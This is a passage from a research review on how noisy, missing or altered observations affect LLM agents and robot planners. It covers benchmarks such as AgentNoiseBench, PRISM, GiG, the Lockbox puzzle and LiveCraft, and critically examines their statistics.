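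Carried-over context comes closest to an observation, because it can include what an agent learned earlier. In one banking task, the agent had to calculate how much value an acquisition would add. The correct answer was (17.1 − 4.5) × 466, or 5,871.6 million dollars. The researchers deleted the 17.1 from the notes of an earlier conversation, but it still appeared twice in a presentation available to the agent. The agent searched the presentation only for the 466, did not ask the user for the missing number, and reported 4.5 × 466, or 2,097.0 million dollars.

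Xu and colleagues read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a task it had solved with unaltered information, to see how often agents notice such problems. In 27 runs, the agent never remarked that a value or conclusion might be wrong. It expressed passing doubt in two, and in one it clearly identified a problem but gave up without asking the user or checking the source. It did not suspect in any of the runs that its input had been altered. The most common first error, in 13 runs, was to accept a wrong value and carry it forward.

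These figures don't give the rate at which agents notice altered information. The sample contains only failures, so it leaves out runs in which the agent noticed a problem and recovered. It covers one model, and the alterations include changed requests and procedures. The language model that made the changes also had instructions to leave no trace. Even so, the contrast with *TurnCost* is suggestive. When agents there received a notice that text was missing, with advice on how to find it, about three quarters of their next actions followed the advice.

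In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite some of the text that tools returned on customer-service tasks (τ²-bench), deliveries and travel bookings (VitaBench), and questions that require a search. Average success across 25 model settings fell from 63.6% to 41.8% on τ²-bench, from 41.4% to 31.8% on VitaBench and from 36.4% to 29.2% on the search questions.

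These drops overstate the effect of damaged text because they also reflect tools that failed outright or returned false answers. Failed calls did the most harm. Incomplete and redundant results had milder effects, but the text gives no separate scores for them. The researchers also optimised the rewriting instructions to hurt the model o3 as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable, whereas ordinary truncation would remove the line whose loss does the most damage only by chance.

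### Training with damaged output

Training an agent on some damaged text might help it cope with such text better. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning to Act under Noise* by training two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, using reinforcement learning with 64 attempts per task. In up to half of the attempts, another language model disturbed the interaction, for example by truncating a tool's output, padding it with irrelevant text or making the user's messages ambiguous.

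Training began without noise, and the researchers increased the noise only when the model's success rate with the current noise was within five points of its rate without it. They also compared each attempt only with others of the same kind, noisy or clean. This avoids much of the problem in AgentHijack's training, where an attempt could score poorly simply because it had the harder disturbance.

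The table shows average success rates across six kinds of task, three from τ²-bench and three from VitaBench. The noisy versions come from AgentNoiseBench. "Ordinary training" uses the same learning algorithm without noise.

| Model and training | Clean tasks | Noisy tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 19.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 28.6% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, training with noise | 29.9% | 25.9% |
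| Qwen3-32B, no extra training | 28.7% | 21.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, ordinary training | 35.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, training with noise | 37.7% | 32.1% |

Compared with ordinary training, training with noise raised scores on noisy tasks by 3.8 points for the smaller model and 4.7 for the larger one. It also raised scores on clean tasks, by 1.3 and 1.8 points respectively. The gap between clean and noisy tasks shrank by more than a third for both models.

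The amount of noise in training affected the results. On food-delivery tasks with noise, Qwen3-8B succeeded 16.0% of the time after ordinary training and 21.5% after training with the full method. When every training attempt was noisy, it succeeded 13.3% of the time, barely above the untrained model's 11.8%. It also did worse on clean tasks, succeeding 14.8% of the time compared with 22.3% with the full method. The model probably needs enough noise-free attempts to learn the task.

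The results don't show how much of the gain came from practice with truncated or padded text, because Chen and colleagues trained on all the disturbances together, including unclear users, failed tools and false answers, and the noisy tests contain the same broad types. On noisy shopping tasks, Qwen3-8B made 11.4 tool calls per task after this training, compared with 13.7 after ordinary training. It may have wasted fewer calls on results it couldn't use, but the count doesn't show which calls it left out.

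## Missed and false sensor readings in simulated worlds

The language model that plans a household robot's actions often receives no camera images, only a list of objects that other software has detected. *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (Lima, Vinci and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement on a real robot with a camera on its arm. The robot points the camera at a table, software recognises the objects and their positions, and another program turns the result into statements such as `on(object, table_1)`. OpenAI's o3 plans from these statements.

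The statements can be out of date as well as wrong. During one long job, the robot put a box on a table without looking at the table again, which worked only because the table still had plenty of free space.

A simulator stores the true state of its world, so it can output a correct list of objects and their locations, and researchers can then add a known amount of error to that list. For example, if a robot has to bring a mug to the desk, the correct list might be `mug_2 on table_1` and `bowl_1 on table_1`.

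| Change to the list | What the planner receives | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Drop an entry | `bowl_1 on table_1` | Search other rooms for a mug |
| Add an entry | The correct list and `mug_7 on shelf_1` | Go to the shelf and try to pick up nothing |
| Alter an entry | `jug_2 on table_1`, `bowl_1 on table_1` | Overlook the mug, or bring it when someone asks for a jug |

*HEAL* (2025), a study of planners that imagine nonexistent objects, warns that these objects can lead to navigation errors, failed actions or unsafe behaviour. In simple game worlds, the planner receives a small map instead of a list, and noise changes some of the map's cells.

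### Missed objects in simulated apartments

*PRISM* (Lim, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests planners on 300 tasks in five simulated apartments. Some tasks name the objects involved, some only hint at a need ("I'm tired"), and some involve handling three or more objects. The agent has 60 steps.

At each step, the agent receives a list of visible objects with their identifiers and states. A language model summarises progress so far and predicts which room to visit next, and a second model call chooses one action. The agent can act only on objects in the current list, so it can't open a fridge that the list leaves out.

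Lim and colleagues ran the noise tests with GPT-5.2 on a subset of 45 tasks. They either removed 20% or 40% of the visible objects from the list or had a vision model identify the objects from the robot's camera image.

| Object list | Success | Average steps | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 74.0% | 26.6 | 113,100 |
| 20% of objects removed | 72.0% | 26.6 | 108,200 |
| 40% of objects removed | 64.0% | 31.0 | 126,600 |
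| From a vision model | 62.0% | 34.0 | 211,800 |

Besides the damaged list of visible objects, the agent received a correct inventory of every room, which a real robot might lack. The inventory showed that the kitchen contained a fridge even when the fridge was missing from the damaged list. Without the inventory, the success rate fell to 60.0% even with complete lists of visible objects. If a robot has to build its own inventory from faulty detections, its success rate could therefore fall much more than these tests suggest.

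Lim and colleagues conclude that the vision model's errors did more harm than removing 40% of objects at random, but the evidence is very weak. All the success rates are multiples of 2%, which fits 50 runs better than the stated 45. If there were 50, the agent succeeded 37, 36, 32 and 31 times, so the last two conditions differ by one run. Even the 12-point drop from the complete list to the vision model is about 1.3 standard errors.

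It's also unclear how many objects the vision model missed. If it missed half of them, the number of errors alone could explain the result, but if it missed only a tenth, the kind of error would matter a great deal.

The vision model only had to name types of object, such as "lamp", and software then added the true identifier of every lamp in view. False detections would have had no identifier to match, so they probably never reached the planner.

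### Misses that repeat

Lim and colleagues' explanation is still plausible. They describe the vision model's errors as systematic and say that it tended to miss objects critical to the task, such as a fridge when the agent had to fill a container. Random removal, by contrast, mostly affects objects that the task doesn't need, and an object missing from one list may well be in the next.

Repeated observations can make up for random misses, but not for objects that a model never recognises. If each list independently leaves out 40% of objects, the chance that a particular object is missing from five lists in a row is about 1%. An agent that needs four objects and gets five lists for each would find all four 96% of the time. If a vision model instead always recognises 95% of objects and never recognises the other 5%, its average miss rate is only an eighth as high, but the agent would find all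 four objects 81% of the time, however often it looked.

Real sensors have persistent blind spots. *Active Noise Floor Estimation for Reliability-Optimal POMDPs* (2026) gives the example of a stereo camera, which measures distance well on textured surfaces but is unreliable near reflective, transparent or plain ones. A robot with such a camera may misjudge the position of a glass on a steel counter every time it looks.

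*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) shows that an agent's success can depend heavily on which details the errors affect. In a controlled experiment, an agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. It planned by predicting future states, and the researchers added errors to those predictions. When the errors affected only irrelevant details, such as the position of a distracting object, the agent succeeded 97% of the time. When most of the error affected details such as the positions of the agent and the key, it succeeded 37% of the time, although the total error was almost the same. The experiment involved neither perception nor a language model, but a detector's average accuracy can be misleading for the same reason, as can an OCR program's character error rate.

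### A stored map and a running transcript

*Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (Li, Yan and Mortazavi, 2026) reports that the GiG planner's performance did not drop when its observations became noisy. GiG stores the scene as a graph of objects linked by relations, such as cheese on top of a table. The paper compares GiG with ReAct and ReCAP, two planners that keep a long transcript of past observations and actions. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting, and ReCAP also divides the task into a tree of smaller goals.

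The test used 100 tasks in a simulated kitchen, such as making a lettuce sandwich. The tasks take 10 to 63 steps. Every ten or every five steps, the researchers randomly added items to the text observation or removed them. The table shows success rates in per cent. The scores without noise match those the paper reports elsewhere for the model Qwen3-235B.

| Planner | No noise | Noise every 10 steps | Noise every 5 steps |
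|---|---|---|---|
| GiG | 93 | 94 | 93 |
| ReAct | 74 | 67 | 62 |
| ReCAP | 71 | 66 | 62 |

Each score comes from 100 tasks, so ReAct's 12-point drop is about 1.8 standard errors and ReCAP's 9-point drop is about 1.4. Neither drop is conclusive, though both planners did worse as noise became more frequent. GiG's lead over ReAct grew from 19 to 31 points, an increase of about 1.6 standard errors.

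Li and colleagues attribute GiG's stability to its graph. Suppose there is a lettuce on table 3, and noise removes it from one observation:

1. At step 14, the observation is correct. GiG's graph and ReAct's transcript both contain the lettuce.
2. At step 15, the observation leaves out the lettuce. Either planner may waste an action, for example by looking for another one.
3. At step 16, the observation is correct again. GiG updates its graph, which now shows the lettuce on table 3. ReAct adds the new observation to its transcript, but the false one stays there, along with any reasoning based on it.
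4. At step 17, GiG's model receives a scene with a lettuce in it. ReAct's model receives a history in which the lettuce was present, disappeared and came back, and has to work out what happened.

With noise every five steps, a transcript of 60 steps contains about 12 false observations.

How well a stored map discards errors depends on its update rule, which the paper describes only in general terms. If the map only adds objects, a false one stays permanently. If it deletes every object missing from the latest observation, any error in that observation becomes an error in the map. A compromise is to delete an object only after it has been missing from several observations in a row, but then the agent is slower to notice that someone has really taken the lettuce.

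GiG's results may not be due to its graph. In this kitchen, each observation describes the whole scene, so one correct observation can repair any earlier error. An agent without a graph could get the same benefit by forgetting old observations. GiG does this too, since its model receives only the current situation, a brief record of the previous step and any relevant past experience. A test in which the agent can't see everything at once would be more informative, because the graph would have to preserve facts missing from the latest observation. Li and colleagues ran GiG in such a setting, the simulated household ALFWorld, but without noise.

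GiG also calculates the result of every possible next action from the game's rules and gives these results to the model. The paper doesn't say whether the noise affected these results. If it didn't, the model could have read the true state from them. With this feature switched off and no noise, GiG still solved 90% of the tasks, so repeating the noise test with the feature off would be a simple check.

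### When the same error returns

A stored map helps little against an error that repeats. If the detector misses the lettuce at every step, each update again records that there is no lettuce.

Keeping probabilities instead of a fixed map doesn't solve this problem by itself. Suppose an agent thinks there is a probability *p* that a mug is on a table, then looks and doesn't detect one. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

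*P*(mug | not detected) = *m* *p* / (*m* *p* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*))

Here *m* is the chance that the detector misses a mug that is there, and *f* is the chance that it reports one that isn't. With *p* = 50%, *m* = 20% and *f* = 5%, the probability that the mug is there falls to 17% after one failed detection, 4% after two and 1% after three.

This is correct only if the looks are independent. If the detector can't recognise this particular mug, the second and third looks provide no new evidence, and the probability should stay at 17%. An agent that still assumes independence becomes more confident in a false conclusion with each look, until it is almost certain.

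The agent needs a different kind of evidence, such as a view from another angle, a reading from another sensor, or an action whose result would reveal the mistake. *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (Fang and Ke, 2025) tested agents that had to learn from the results of their actions. In one task, an agent mixes paints from labelled tubes to produce a target colour. In the harder version, labels may be wrong and rereading them doesn't correct the error, but the agent can discover the real colours by mixing paints. The table gives success rates in per cent.

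| Agent and model | Correct labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48 | 2 |
| ReAct, GPT-4o | 42 | 6 |
| InfoSeeker, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76 | 14 |
| InfoSeeker, GPT-4o | 84 | 36 |

Fang and Ke's own method, InfoSeeker, prompts the model to test its assumptions before it plans. With wrong labels, it did better than ReAct, but its number of successes still fell by more than half. Both models are old, and a current one might design better experiments.

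A failed plan can also point to a missing fact. *SCOPE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses this to repair household scenes that a language model has written as training data. If no plan can open the fridge because the scene description doesn't list it as openable, the program adds that property and plans again. This is safe in an invented scene, where adding a fact makes it true. A robot would have to treat the added fact as a guess, because the fridge door might be locked.

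### Paying for another look

Gathering more evidence takes time or energy, so it isn't always worthwhile. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) uses a classic puzzle in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and listening for the tiger loses 1. If the agent is right about the safe door with probability *p*, opening it beats listening again when 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*) > −1, which means *p* must be above 90%.

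If each reading is right 85% of the time, two independent readings that agree raise the probability of being right to 97%. An agent that receives only the latest reading can't get past 85% unless it keeps a running estimate.

*Risk-Aware Decision Policies for Agents Under Noisy Perception* (Szczecina, 2026) simulated creatures that follow fixed rules, without a language model, and sometimes mistake predators for food. Creatures that always acted on their best guess survived for about 650 of 750 steps when 20% of labels were wrong, but only about 200 when half were. Those that used energy to take a more accurate look whenever they were less than 65% sure survived longest at every noise level, although more of them starved as the noise increased.

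In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) gave language models a similar choice in a grid game. The agent has to collect three keys and leave through a door, but it sees only the 5 × 5 block of cells around it. Noise makes some cells appear as the wrong type or as unknown. In the main experiment, the error rate ranged from 0 to 20% across games, so an average view had two or three wrong cells. The agent can spend energy on SCAN, which widens its view for one step, or on MEASURE, which reveals nearby hidden cells.

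Five models played 50 games on each of three grid sizes. GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash won between 22% and 50% of their games, depending on the grid size, and Qwen3-235B won one of its 150 games. These scores don't measure the effect of noise alone, because the games also had spreading hazards, failed moves, sudden teleports and changing rules.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka therefore ran another test, without Qwen3, in which only the observation noise varied. Gemini 3 Flash did worse at high noise, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did best at moderate noise. The researchers suggest that some noise may help an agent adapt to uncertainty.

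With only five games at each noise level, chance explains the results equally well. If a model's true success rate were 60% at every level, its scores at any two levels would differ by 40 percentage points or more about a third of the time. The test is too small to show whether moderate noise helps, harms or has no effect.

It is also unknown whether agents sensed more when their readings were less reliable, because Pezeshkpour and Hruschka don't report how much agents sensed at each noise level. In the main games, all the models except Qwen3 did most of their scanning and measuring in the first few steps and then mainly moved. GPT-5 mini sensed the most and needed the fewest steps in the games it won, but it didn't have the highest success rate on any grid size.

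The closest evidence comes from a separate test with hidden cells. As the share of hidden cells rose, GPT-5 mini went from never using MEASURE to using it 2.6 times on average. But a special symbol normally marks hidden cells, while nothing marks a hazard that appears as empty floor.

The game also gives agents little reason to spend resources on protection against misread cells. SCAN shows more cells but isn't described as making them more accurate, and MEASURE is available only in games with hidden cells. If the noise changes from step to step, an agent can get a fresh reading of nearby cells by making its next move. A better test would offer an action that uses resources to reduce the error rate, as in Szczecina's simulation, and count how often agents use it at each noise level. The existing recordings could provide a partial answer, since the noise level varied across the 150 main games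 that each model played.

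## A robot puzzle in which noisier observations raised success

In *Probing Embodied LLMs*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) found that a language model solved almost three times as many trials of a mechanical puzzle when 40% of the reports about its actions were false as when every report was true. By contrast, a planner succeeded less often when PRISM left more objects off its list. A sensitivity curve is non-monotonic when, as in the puzzle, success rises with noise at first and falls only later.

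### Four joints that lock one another

The puzzle, called the Lockbox, is a wooden panel with two sliding bars and two levers. Each of these four joints has two positions, and some joints lock others. The agent wins by pulling the leftmost lever. It has to work out from successful and failed moves which joint locks which.

Li, Zenkri and colleagues (2024), in *A Biologically Inspired Design Principle for Building Robust Robotic Systems*, describe what appears to be the same box:

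- Bar C always moves. In one position it locks lever D, and in the other it locks lever A, the target.
- Bar B moves only when lever D is in the right position.
- Lever A moves only when bars B and C are both in the right position.

If C locks D at the start, the shortest solution is C, D, B, C, A. The agent has to move C out of the way and later put it back.

In the physical experiment, the model named a joint and a robot arm with a soft hand tried to move it. The arm then returned to its starting pose and a camera took a new picture. Zenkri and Brock gave OpenAI's o1 ten trials of up to 20 steps with each of three inputs: colour images, colour images with depth, and text giving the exact position of every joint. They counted a misreading whenever the model was wrong about what an action had changed.

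| Input | Trials solved | Steps to reach 80% success | Average share of changes misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour images | 8 of 10 | 11 | 21.7% |
| Images with depth | 8 of 10 | between the other two | 26.8% |
| Exact state | 8 of 10 | 15 | 4.9% |

It is odd that the model ever misread the exact state, since it only had to compare two short texts. Zenkri and Brock think the model probably hallucinated changes that the text contradicted.

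For comparison, the researchers tested a fixed strategy modelled on how people solve such puzzles. It tries every joint, then works through the combinations of free joints, retrying the locked ones after each combination. Given the exact state, it solved all ten trials and reached 80% success within nine steps. Accurate observations are therefore very useful to a solver that keeps track of what it has tried.

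The physical results are weak evidence that worse observations help. When eight of ten trials succeed, success reaches 80% only when the slowest successful trial ends, so the gap between 11 and 15 steps depends on one trial in each condition. The model also misread the images with depth most often but wasn't fastest with them.

Images may also contain useful information that the exact state's list of positions lacks, such as whether a bar is blocking a lever. The model could then plan better from images even though it misreads them more often.

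### Flipping the reports

To remove such visual clues, Zenkri and Brock simulated the Lockbox and described it to the model only in text. They added noise by flipping the reported outcome of an action with a fixed probability. If the agent pushes a locked bar and the report is flipped, the agent is wrongly told that the bar moved.

The experiment used GPT-4o because o1 would have cost too much. It tested flip probabilities from 0% to 60% in steps of 10 points, with 30 trials at each level. With accurate reports, GPT-4o solved 7 of 30 trials (23.3%). At 40%, it solved about 2.85 times as many, which corresponds to 20 of 30. Success declined at higher levels.

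The rise from 7 to 20 successes is about 3.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even after allowing for picking the best of six noisy levels. It is much less certain where the peak lies. The 95% confidence interval for 20 successes in 30 trials runs from 47% to 83%, and two levels would have to differ by about 24 percentage points to stand out from chance. Zenkri and Brock fitted a quadratic curve to the results, and a quadratic has exactly one turning point whatever the data look like.

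### How much a flipped report reveals

Information theory gives the value of an unreliable yes-or-no report. If the two outcomes are equally likely beforehand and the report is wrong with probability *p*, it provides this many bits of information:

*I*(*p*) = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.4, this is 1 − 0.529 − 0.442, or 0.029 bits. A report that is always right provides one bit.

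| Flip probability | Bits per report |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.53 |
| 20% | 0.28 |
| 30% | 0.12 |
| 40% | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0.00 |
| 60% | 0.03 |

GPT-4o did best at a flip probability of 40%, when its observations gave it almost no information. At that level, all 20 reports in a trial together provide at most about 0.6 bits, less than one truthful answer to a yes-or-no question. A single report that a joint moved raises the probability that it did from 50% to only 60%. To be 95% sure of a fact, an agent would need eight more reports in favour of it than against it.

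This calculation assumes that no later observation corrects a flipped report. The agent receives a description of the joints at every step, and Zenkri and Brock don't specify whether a joint shown in the wrong position stays wrong in the next one. If the next description shows the joint's true position, the agent learns it one step late and can still track the joints fairly well.

When 60% of the reports are wrong, they are as informative as when 40% are wrong, but only to an agent that knows to believe the opposite of what it reads. An agent that takes them at face value is wrong more often than right, which could explain the decline.

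An agent that used its information perfectly could never gain from these flips. It could flip accurate reports at random itself, at the same rate, so accurate reports must be at least as useful to it as noisy ones. The gain at 40% must therefore come from a flaw in how GPT-4o used accurate reports.

### Repeated actions as an explanation

Zenkri and Brock suggest that the flaw is a tendency to repeat actions. When the agent pushes a locked joint, nothing changes, so its next observation is the same as the last and gives it no reason to act differently. If a sensor falsely reports that the joint moved, the observation changes and the agent tries something else.

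*Human-in-the-Loop Synthesis for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2018) gives a theoretical basis for this, noting that random choices can partly replace memory. An agent that always reacts to the same observation with the same action will push a locked bar forever. If it sometimes chooses at random, it will eventually push another one.

To measure repetition, Zenkri and Brock define an action loop as a sequence of three or more actions that occurs at least twice in a trial. Loops were most common without noise, at about 80%. They were least common near a 40% flip probability, about 26% rarer than without noise, and became more common again at higher noise levels. The correlation between loops and success was −0.69.

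This correlation doesn't show that loops caused the failures, because failed trials also leave more time for a sequence to recur. A failed trial always lasts 20 steps, while a successful one ends as soon as the target moves. If an agent chose among four joints at random, roughly three quarters of its 20-step trials would contain a repeated sequence of three actions, compared with fewer than a fifth of its ten-step trials. A fairer measure would count loops only in, say, the first eight steps of every trial.

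### What a blind agent would achieve

If noise helps by making the agent's choices more random, the obvious control is an agent that chooses at random, but Zenkri and Brock don't include one. This control matters because a language model can do worse than random choice. In Potapov's *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026), GPT-4o Mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, did worse than a random walk on all seven sets of text-based mazes with hidden walls. On the simplest set, GPT-4o Mini solved 11% of the mazes, the random walk solved 24.3% and the newer GPT-5 Mini solved 65%.

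This control can be calculated for the Lockbox from the locking rules in the 2024 paper. Suppose the simulation follows these rules and starts with D, B and A unmoved. An agent that picks one of the four joints at random at each step solves the puzzle within 20 steps 23% of the time if C initially locks D, and 31% of the time if C starts in its other position. With perfect information, GPT-4o solved the puzzle 23.3% of the time, so it did no better than random choice.

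At the 40% noise level, it did at least twice as well as random choice, so randomness alone doesn't explain the peak. But a different blind strategy would do just as well as GPT-4o did there. An agent could pick an order for the four joints and repeat it regardless of what it observes. With the order A, B, C, D, and with C locking D at the start, this happens:

| Step | Joint | Result |
|---|---|---|
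| 1 | A | Locked |
| 2 | B | Locked |
| 3 | C | Moves and frees D |
| 4 | D | Moves and frees B |
| 5 | A | Locked |
| 6 | B | Moves |
| 7 | C | Moves back and frees A |
| 8 | D | Locked |
| 9 | A | Moves, and the puzzle is solved |

Wherever C starts, 16 of the 24 possible orders solve the puzzle within 13 steps and the other eight never solve it. An agent that picked an order at random would therefore succeed 67% of the time, the same as GPT-4o's best success rate.

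The match shows that GPT-4o's best score required no information about the state of the box, though it doesn't show that GPT-4o cycled through the joints. It also complicates the explanation based on loops, because the nine steps in the table solve the puzzle even though they contain the sequence A, B, C, D twice and so count as an action loop. Repetition is harmful when it leaves out a joint the agent needs or tries the joints in an unhelpful order.

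Blind cycling works here because the puzzle is small and a mistake wastes only one step. It would do much worse with more joints or with moves that can't be undone, and so might an agent that depends on false reports to vary its actions.

### Do newer models still get stuck?

Both OpenAI models are old, and Zenkri and Brock leave open whether the effect occurs in newer ones. No one seems to have repeated the flipping experiment with a current model, but some current models have trouble with a similar puzzle. *RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tested models that control a simulated robot through camera images. In one task, a chain of sliding bolts holds a lid shut. A cover sometimes hides how the bolts block each other, so the model has to find the order by trying the bolts. The table gives success rates in per cent for chains of four or five bolts.

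| Model | Mechanism visible | Mechanism hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.4 | 96.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 72.2 | 60.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.4 | 36.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100 | 34.6 |

In 12 of 26 failed attempts, Opus 5.5 pulled a blocked bolt three or more times without changing its plan. Some of the repeated pulls may have been reasonable, because a robot's grip can slip. GPT-6 Astra succeeded just as often with the mechanism hidden, but needed about 120 steps instead of 85. False reports about failed moves would do little to help a model that already learns well from those moves.

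People also get stuck. In a study described in Science of Intelligence's *When problem-solving gets physical*, people solved a virtual lockbox with a computer mouse and often returned to arrangements that had already failed. When each move took 2.5 seconds longer or required physical effort, they explored better and repeated fewer mistakes, without any loss of information.

Training can also reduce repetition without altering observations. *DeLoop* (2026) defines a loop as a repeated tool call that returns the same observation, and trains a model to avoid such calls. Its method cut the loop rate of Qwen3-8B from 57.3% to 6.1% on one set of tasks. However, *TIDE* (2026), which measures how agents improve during a task, found that some agents performed poorly even though they rarely repeated themselves.

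### Separating perception from planning

Noise removes information, which can only hurt an agent that plans well. It also disturbs the agent's habits, which may help if the agent plans badly. In the Lockbox simulation, the second effect apparently outweighed the first. In another agent, the two could cancel out, and the flat sensitivity curve could be mistaken for robust perception. Zenkri and Brock warn against interpreting the higher success rate as better reasoning.

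The result doesn't justify degrading an agent's observations. A developer who wants more varied actions can add randomness to the agent's choices while keeping its observations accurate, so that it can still detect when a move has failed.

In *CME-SpectrumBench* (2026), which tests models on physics data, slight noise also improved one of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers. The paper suggests that the noise may have pushed the model away from a wrong shortcut. But this is a single example, and scores fell overall as noise increased.

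An experiment could measure the two effects separately. Researchers would run the Lockbox with accurate and with flipped reports, each with and without a program that substitutes a random other joint when the agent repeats a failed move and the true state of the box is unchanged. Refusing the move may not be enough. *DeLoop* blocked repeated calls, but Qwen3-8B still proposed them in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the block. If the program raised success with accurate reports, and flipped reports lowered success while the program was running, the benefit of noise would have come from breaking up repetition.

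## Whether a second observation channel improves success

A second observation channel could raise an agent's success when every channel works, and it could reduce the drop in success when one channel is blurred, cut short or out of date. An experiment can show one benefit without showing the other.

### What two channels can correct

Suppose an agent needs to know whether a box on a form is ticked. The screenshot and the accessibility tree each give the wrong answer 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 81% of cases (0.9²), both are wrong in 1% (0.1²), and exactly one is wrong in the other 18%. Comparing the channels can reveal an error only in that 18%, because they agree in all other cases.

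The benefit depends on how the agent handles conflicts between the channels. If it always believes the screenshot, or picks a channel at random, it is still wrong 10% of the time. If it checks every conflict, for example by zooming in, and always finds the truth, its error rate falls to 1%. If the checks find the truth only nine times in ten, its error rate is 2.8%.

Channels often fail together. An OCR transcript of a blurred screenshot contains errors that come from the blur, and a page that changes while the agent is thinking makes both the screenshot and the tree out of date. If each channel is wrong with probability *p* and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then:

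*P*(both wrong) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

*P*(conflict) = 2(1 − *ρ*)*p*(1 − *p*)

| Correlation *ρ* | Conflicts | Errors left after perfect checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 14.4% | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 9.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.8 | 3.6% | 8.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 10.0% |

As errors in the two channels become more correlated, the channels disagree less often and more errors go undetected. An agent whose channels rarely disagree may therefore have two good channels or one fault that affects both.

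Now suppose blur raises the screenshot's error rate to 30%, while the tree stays at 10% and the errors are independent.

| What the agent does | Errors, clean | Errors, blurred screenshot | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has only the screenshot | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| Has both, believes the screenshot | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| Has both, believes the tree | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| Has both, resolves every conflict | 1% | 3% | 2 points |

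If an agent always relies on the accessibility tree, adding the tree to its screenshots doesn't improve success under clean conditions but fully protects the agent against blur. In a game, by contrast, a line of text with the player's coordinates may raise success under clean conditions because the screen doesn't show them, but it can't replace a blurred view of an approaching monster. A second channel protects the agent only if it contains the information that the first one lost.

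Testing whether a second observation channel protects an agent from degraded input requires measuring its success rate with one channel and with two, each under clean and degraded conditions. The second channel protects the agent if degradation lowers the success rate less with two channels than with one.

### Adding text to screenshots in Minecraft

In *LiveCraft*, Xie, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested agents in Minecraft. One experiment varied what the agents observed but kept their keyboard and mouse controls the same. It used eight stages of the survival game, such as making stone tools or mining diamonds, with 89 checkpoints in all. The score was the average share of a stage's checkpoints that the agent passed. The game paused while the agent was thinking.

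In one condition, the agent received screenshots of 960 × 540 pixels. In another, each screenshot came with a text readout of the player's position, orientation, health, hunger, inventory and the block in the crosshairs. In a third, a longer text description of the surroundings replaced the screenshots. The researchers also repeated two conditions with tool commands, such as "mine this block", instead of the keyboard and mouse.

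| System | Screenshots, keyboard and mouse | Screenshots and readout, keyboard and mouse | Text only, keyboard and mouse | Screenshots, tool commands | Text only, tool commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.4 | 55.8 | 38.6 | 32.6 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21.0 | 30.7 | 42.2 | 29.8 | 70.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15.8 | 22.7 | 27.7 | 16.0 | 75.7 |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 21.4 | 23.7 | 45.1 | 24.4 | 45.2 |

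The readout raised the scores of all four systems, with gains ranging from 2.3 points for GLM (about two checkpoints) to 17.4 for Opus. The size of each gain is uncertain because each system played each stage only once per condition. There is stronger evidence that the readout helps, because it also raised all four scores when the game kept running while the agent was thinking. If the readout had no effect and the comparisons were independent, all eight scores would rise by chance about 1 time in 256.

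The readout partly repeats the screen, which already shows health and hunger as bars. It also adds information the screen doesn't show, such as coordinates and the full inventory when the inventory screen is closed. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of repetition from the benefit of added information. Xie and colleagues attributed 65 of the 224 failed runs with screenshots to getting lost, more than to any other cause, so the coordinates may account for much of the gain.

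DeepSeek, GLM and GPT-6 Astra did better still with text alone, by 5.0 to 21.4 points compared with screenshots plus the readout. These gains could come entirely from better text, because the text-only condition also lists nearby blocks and creatures, which the readout leaves out. Without a condition that combines screenshots with the full text, we can't tell whether the screenshots also distracted the three systems.

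Opus's results are the clearest evidence that two channels can be better than either alone. It scored almost the same with screenshots alone as with the full text alone, and about 17 points higher with screenshots and the readout together, even though the readout contains less than the full text. It apparently used the screenshots for layout details that the text didn't describe.

The value of an observation also depends on the actions available. When Opus used the keyboard and mouse, switching from screenshots to text made no difference to its score. When it used screenshots, switching from the keyboard and mouse to tool commands lowered its score by 5.8 points. Making both changes raised it by 42.6 points. A tool command needs an exact target, which the text supplies and a screenshot doesn't. Researchers who change observations and actions together therefore can't attribute the whole gain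 to the observation.

### Screenshots, trees and both

The original 2024 OSWorld study compared the same channels on desktop tasks. GPT-4o solved 5.0% of the tasks with screenshots, 11.4% with the accessibility tree and 11.2% with both. Adding the tree to the screenshots more than doubled success, but adding the screenshots to the tree made almost no difference. A second channel can therefore seem valuable only because the first one was poor, so it is fairer to compare using both channels with using the better one alone. The tree listed the positions of elements, so GPT-4o didn't have to locate them in the image. Current models are far better at locating elements, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

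In *HealthAdminBench*, Bedi, Welch and colleagues (2026) found that the tree can still have a large advantage. Their 135 tasks involve hospital paperwork, such as requesting an insurer's approval for a treatment, in four simulated web applications. A task counts as solved only if every part is right.

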